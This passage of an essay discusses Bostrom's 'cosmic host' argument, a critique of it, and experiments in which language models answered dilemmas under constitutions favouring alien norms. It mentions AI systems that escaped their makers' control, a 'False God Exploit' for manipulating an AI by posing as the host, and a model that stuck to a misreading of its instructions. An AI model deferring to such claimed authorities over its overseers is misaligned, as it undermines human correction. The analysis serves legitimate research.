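### Deferring instead of choosing what seems fair

An agent looking for a focal point takes part as an equal, and its main evidence about everyone else is its own sense of what stands out. Bostrom instead asks which norms others have already established. In his view, the cosmic order determines even how hard a civilisation may push for its own goals, so he warns it against insisting on the voting rule it finds fairest.

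The two approaches can lead to different actions. Suppose Alder finds the Nash bargaining solution obviously fair but discovers that older civilisations use the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Alder should switch, whether it aims to defer to them or to coordinate with them. Now suppose Alder discovers that they give newcomers a tenth of what either solution would. Bostrom's argument still gives Alder some reason to comply, while an agent that resists exploitation, like Yudkowsky's, would refuse.

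In the 2022 draft, Bostrom suggests that newcomers could still influence norms by freely contributing arguments and evidence, but would need some kind of budget to push for norms they merely preferred. They might earn this budget through their own strength and resources, receive it under a cosmic welfare norm, or get it as a gift from a generous member of the host.

He also warns that the host may judge how we reach a decision as well as the decision itself. A "hard maximizing mindset" might be wrong, he writes, and game theory "may be morally suspect". The draft is an outline and gives no argument for the second remark, but the 2022 draft suggests one: morality may require us to value other people's interests for their own sake, so someone who behaves well only to avoid punishment could be morally defective. The host also has a practical reason to prefer concern for others, since a civilisation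 that cooperates only after calculating its advantage may stop when the calculation changes.

If Bostrom is right, comparing bargaining solutions to find the best terms could make Alder a less welcome partner. But in his own account, distant members might coordinate by basing their choices on what they expect others to choose, which would be hard to do without some game theory. A civilisation could use game theory to understand others without using it to extract as much as possible from them.

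### Can you defer to a norm you have to guess?

Bostrom acknowledges that without direct communication, we may be able to learn the host's moral opinions only through our own moral thinking. If Alder concludes that equal gains are fair and then asks what the host would think, it may reach the same conclusion again and mistake this for deference.

He replies that imagining another point of view can still help. Someone in a dispute can ask how a disinterested observer would see it, and a species can ask what beings with a different evolutionary history would believe. This can change Alder's answer if Alder knows which way it is likely to be biased. Suppose Alder thinks it deserves 60 per cent of the gains, but has noticed that its regions usually claim 10 percentage points more than a neutral judge would give them. Imagining the host's view would then lower its claim to 50 per cent. This correction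 is useful, but Alder could have made it without believing in a host.

The 2022 draft offers some guesses at the norms: avoiding harm to things the host probably cares about, supporting cooperation that benefits everyone, contributing resources to the common pool, and being modest and willing to learn. These are probably good advice for most newcomers, but like Critch's verdicts on stealing and trade, none of them specifies a division.

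A young civilisation that is unsure what it deserves could err on the side of claiming too little. Suppose two civilisations, Alder and Birch, must each claim a share of 100 without talking, and both get nothing if their claims add up to more than 100. Each is independently equally likely to think it deserves 40 or 60. If they claim what they think they deserve, they clash a quarter of the time and get 35 each on average. If both subtract 10, they never clash and average 40 each. But if only Alder subtracts 10, its average falls to 27.5. Alder therefore benefits from modesty here only if it has reason to expect Birch to be modest too.

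Deference also fails if every civilisation suppresses its own judgement and tries to copy the others, because there would be no norms to copy. Bostrom's host avoids this problem if its older members settled their norms in some other way, perhaps by meeting. If those members have never met either, they face the same problem as Alder and Birch.

Bostrom suggests that we could also wait, keeping our options open until we receive information from the host or come closer to knowing as much as it does. But he points out that the host might care what we do now, particularly if our choices determine whether our descendants will want to follow its norms. He thinks the most important of these choices is what kind of superintelligence we build.

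### What the host might want us to build

Bostrom thinks that unless the host has direct access to our region, it may currently have little influence here, because we know little about cosmic norms, often don't care about them, and can do very little beyond the surface of one planet. A superintelligence would be better at working out the norms and the reasons for following them, and would have far more power to act on them. He concludes that the host may want us to build a superintelligence, provided it expects our region to go better as a result.

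He argues that we should aim for a superintelligence that is a "good cosmic citizen", meaning that it respects the host's norms, cooperates widely and doesn't push its own interests too hard. The norms might let it use some of its resources however it liked. If the host's members were in conflict, it might help them make peace. A superintelligence fully aligned with the host would even shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer this. One that was less aligned but still cooperative could be a useful trading partner, while a quarrelsome one might be unwelcome.

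Bostrom then asks whether the host would want us to hurry. He tentatively thinks the passage of time itself matters fairly little, since a century is negligible on an astronomical scale, although a host that cares about people alive today might disagree. He worries more that a delay could prevent superintelligence from ever being built. He thinks natural disasters are very unlikely to destroy us within a few centuries, but that new weapons might. Governments might also use AI to enforce a single ideology permanently.

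Bostrom distinguishes between two six-month pauses. In the first, a developer that is a year ahead of its rivals voluntarily stops to check its safety measures. This pause tends to be self-limiting, because the rivals will eventually catch up. In the second, campaigners persuade world leaders to ban running all advanced AI models for six months. He thinks this pause is more likely to become permanent, because opinions may harden and the enforcement agencies may gain power during the ban.

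He concludes that, other things being equal, the host appears to disfavour delays that significantly increase the chance that we never build superintelligence. The host may prefer us to solve the alignment problem (how to make an AI system pursue the goals we intend) before building superintelligence, as long as the delay doesn't significantly increase that chance and the result is friendly enough to the host.

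A delay could also change what kind of superintelligence we build. Suppose the host values a cooperative superintelligence at 1, none at 0 and a hostile one at −1. Suppose also that without a delay, the chances are 60 per cent cooperative, 38 per cent hostile and 2 per cent none, for an expected value of 0.22. With a delay, they are 70 per cent cooperative, 20 per cent hostile and 10 per cent none, for an expected value of 0.50. The host would then prefer the delay, even though it makes failure to build a superintelligence five times as likely.

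Bostrom considers the effect on character potentially important but can't tell whether it favours developing superintelligence earlier or later. More time might help us solve alignment. But developing superintelligence earlier might leave less spare computing power for it to exploit, so its abilities would grow less explosively at first and be easier to manage.

It is also unclear whether the host would want our AI to share human values. If failed alignment tends to produce AI systems with competing, insatiable goals, the host might prefer us to succeed. If most of the host consists of AI systems that escaped their makers' control and share one goal, it might prefer us to fail in the same way. Even an AI with apparently identical values might not help. If every member wants high reward for itself, another AI that wants the same for itself does nothing for them. Bostrom suspects that the host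 would care more about how cooperative a new AI was than about its particular goals. He presents these points as some relevant considerations, not an overall judgement about what to do.

### What the argument takes for granted

A critique from March 2026 breaks Bostrom's argument into five claims, each of which depends on the ones before it. Advanced civilisations must be rational in some sense we can understand, some of them must be able to coordinate over vast distances, and they must have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole. Some of those preferences must give us moral or prudential reasons to act, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each claim had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five were true would be about a third.

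The critic identifies three ways cosmic norms could form. The first is contact, where civilisations trade, negotiate or fight. If they meet only at their borders, they may be able to agree only on what each can check from there. The second is influence, where a civilisation shapes what happens in regions it doesn't control, perhaps because this takes fewer resources than conquest. The third is correlation between the decisions of civilisations that reason alike. The critic considers this the most speculative because alien minds might use very different decision theories.

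A rule might also emerge without being a norm, a word the critic reserves for standards that several parties expect one another to follow. If a rule holds only because a stronger party can impose it with almost no effort, the critic calls it domination. Obeying might still be wise, but the moral case for it would be weaker.

Many advanced civilisations might take no part in any of this:

- Some might be indifferent to what happens elsewhere, or think it wrong to interfere.
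- Some might hide because they expect strangers to attack.
- The writer Stanisław Lem imagined civilisations that stop expanding and merge into their surroundings.
- John Smart suggests that they turn inwards, towards ever smaller and denser forms of computing, and avoid sending messages that would make younger civilisations more alike.
- Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković have proposed that they might sleep for billions of years until the universe is cooler and computing is more efficient.
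- Ćirković also suggests that intelligence could fade once a civilisation has adapted so well that nothing surprises it.

Armstrong and Sandberg offer a partial answer to the first group. Even if most of a civilisation opposes expansion, a small faction could launch probes once doing so takes few enough resources. But a host made up of such factions might represent only a small minority of advanced civilisations. The critic thinks this would weaken the host's claim to moral authority, and notes that the sleepers might wake up and reject its decisions. Being a minority would weaken the argument from ECL less, because ECL doesn't need most agents to take part.

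The critic is also unsure that intelligence leads to anything like human reasoning. Octopuses manipulate objects skilfully but have never built radio telescopes, and an alien species could be well adapted to its world without moral concepts. If any norms suit very different minds, the critic's candidates are keeping accurate beliefs, giving some weight to everyone whose welfare matters, preventing extreme suffering first, cooperating more with agents whose choices are more closely linked to your own, and avoiding irreversible mistakes. The critic concedes that the priority on suffering is controversial.

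We may also be among the first advanced civilisations. If so, there is no host to defer to yet, and the norms we spread might become the ones that later arrivals have to learn. Reasoning alone may not tell us whether we are early. The critic suggests that even a superintelligence might need evidence from searches for alien life.

### Tests on language models

Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be more willing than humans to follow cosmic norms. The critic tested whether current language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, would favour such norms if told to, and *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* reports the results.

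The author started with 37 principles based on an early public constitution for Anthropic's Claude models. Six AI delegates proposed changes to every principle, and another model combined these into a new constitution. One version assumed a 10 per cent chance that the cosmic host exists, and another assumed 90 per cent. The project's web page, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, lists the delegates' ethical outlooks, which included Kantian ethics, virtue ethics and a specially designed cosmic-host view.

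Models then responded to 30 moral dilemmas inspired by science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths, with and without a constitution in the prompt. In each dilemma, one option put human welfare first, one put reducing suffering first and one followed the host's preferences. Most tests used three runs.

Without a constitution, Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's option 18 per cent of the time, compared with 3 to 7 per cent for Claude Opus models and 0 to 11 per cent for OpenAI's GPT models. The 90 per cent constitution raised Gemini's figure to 35 per cent, while the 10 per cent version lowered it by 15 percentage points. GPT-5.1 moved slightly away from the host under the 90 per cent version. Three Claude models each responded differently, as these changes in percentage points show:

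| Model | Human welfare | Reducing suffering | Following the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −18 | +15 | +4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −14 | +5 | +10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −3 | 0 | +3 |

With 30 dilemmas, changing one answer moves a result by 3.3 points, so the smallest changes here mean little. Gemini's 17-point increase equals about five dilemmas.

The constitution's instructions could also conflict, because it encouraged cosmic cooperation but gave absolute priority to preventing severe suffering. In a dilemma about a machine that simulated trillions of suffering beings, several models switched from the host's option to reducing suffering when given the constitution.

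To test whether talk of aliens was driving the results, the author wrote another constitution that mentioned neither aliens nor simulations but kept the idea of choosing a policy that similar agents everywhere could follow. With this constitution, Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's option 25 points more often than with none. The author takes this as a sign that Gemini was responding to the decision theory. However, this constitution also dropped the priority on suffering, which could explain part of the increase. A document of similar length with scrambled reasoning would be a better control, which the author proposes as a future test.

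On separate questions based on Newcomb's problem, the 90 per cent constitution moved Gemini 3 Pro towards EDT by 29 points, Claude Opus 4.5 by 12 and GPT-5.1 by 6. Opus therefore became more sympathetic to the reasoning behind ECL but remained reluctant to put the host first.

These tests provide little evidence about whether a superintelligence could discover cosmic norms, because the dilemmas identified which option the host would prefer. They also don't show that advanced minds would agree about whether to follow such norms. Models from three companies on one planet, presumably trained on much of the same human writing, had different priorities. These differences may only reflect how each company trained its models. When Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the new version chose the host's option less often, both with no constitution and with the 90 per cent one. The author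 acknowledges that AI models wrote the dilemmas and constitutions, so the tests may partly measure how models respond to AI-written science fiction.

The author also had models discuss Bostrom's paper. Claude Opus 4.1 played both sides of one debate, and the side told to be slightly sympathetic to the host had essentially given in by about the 24th turn. One argument in the debate was that deferring to aliens and deferring to the makers of a simulation require different justifications. Gemini warned that if an AI system will defer to a cosmic host, someone could take control of it by pretending to speak for the host. It called this the "False God Exploit".

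An AI could also misunderstand its instructions without anyone deceiving it. In two panel discussions, Gemini 3 Pro had the 10 per cent constitution in its prompt but insisted that the document expressed about 90 per cent confidence in the host. The other two models corrected it with exact quotations. In one discussion, Gemini never accepted the correction and accused them of inventing a more comfortable document. The author could not reproduce the error later and suspects it was specific to that model.
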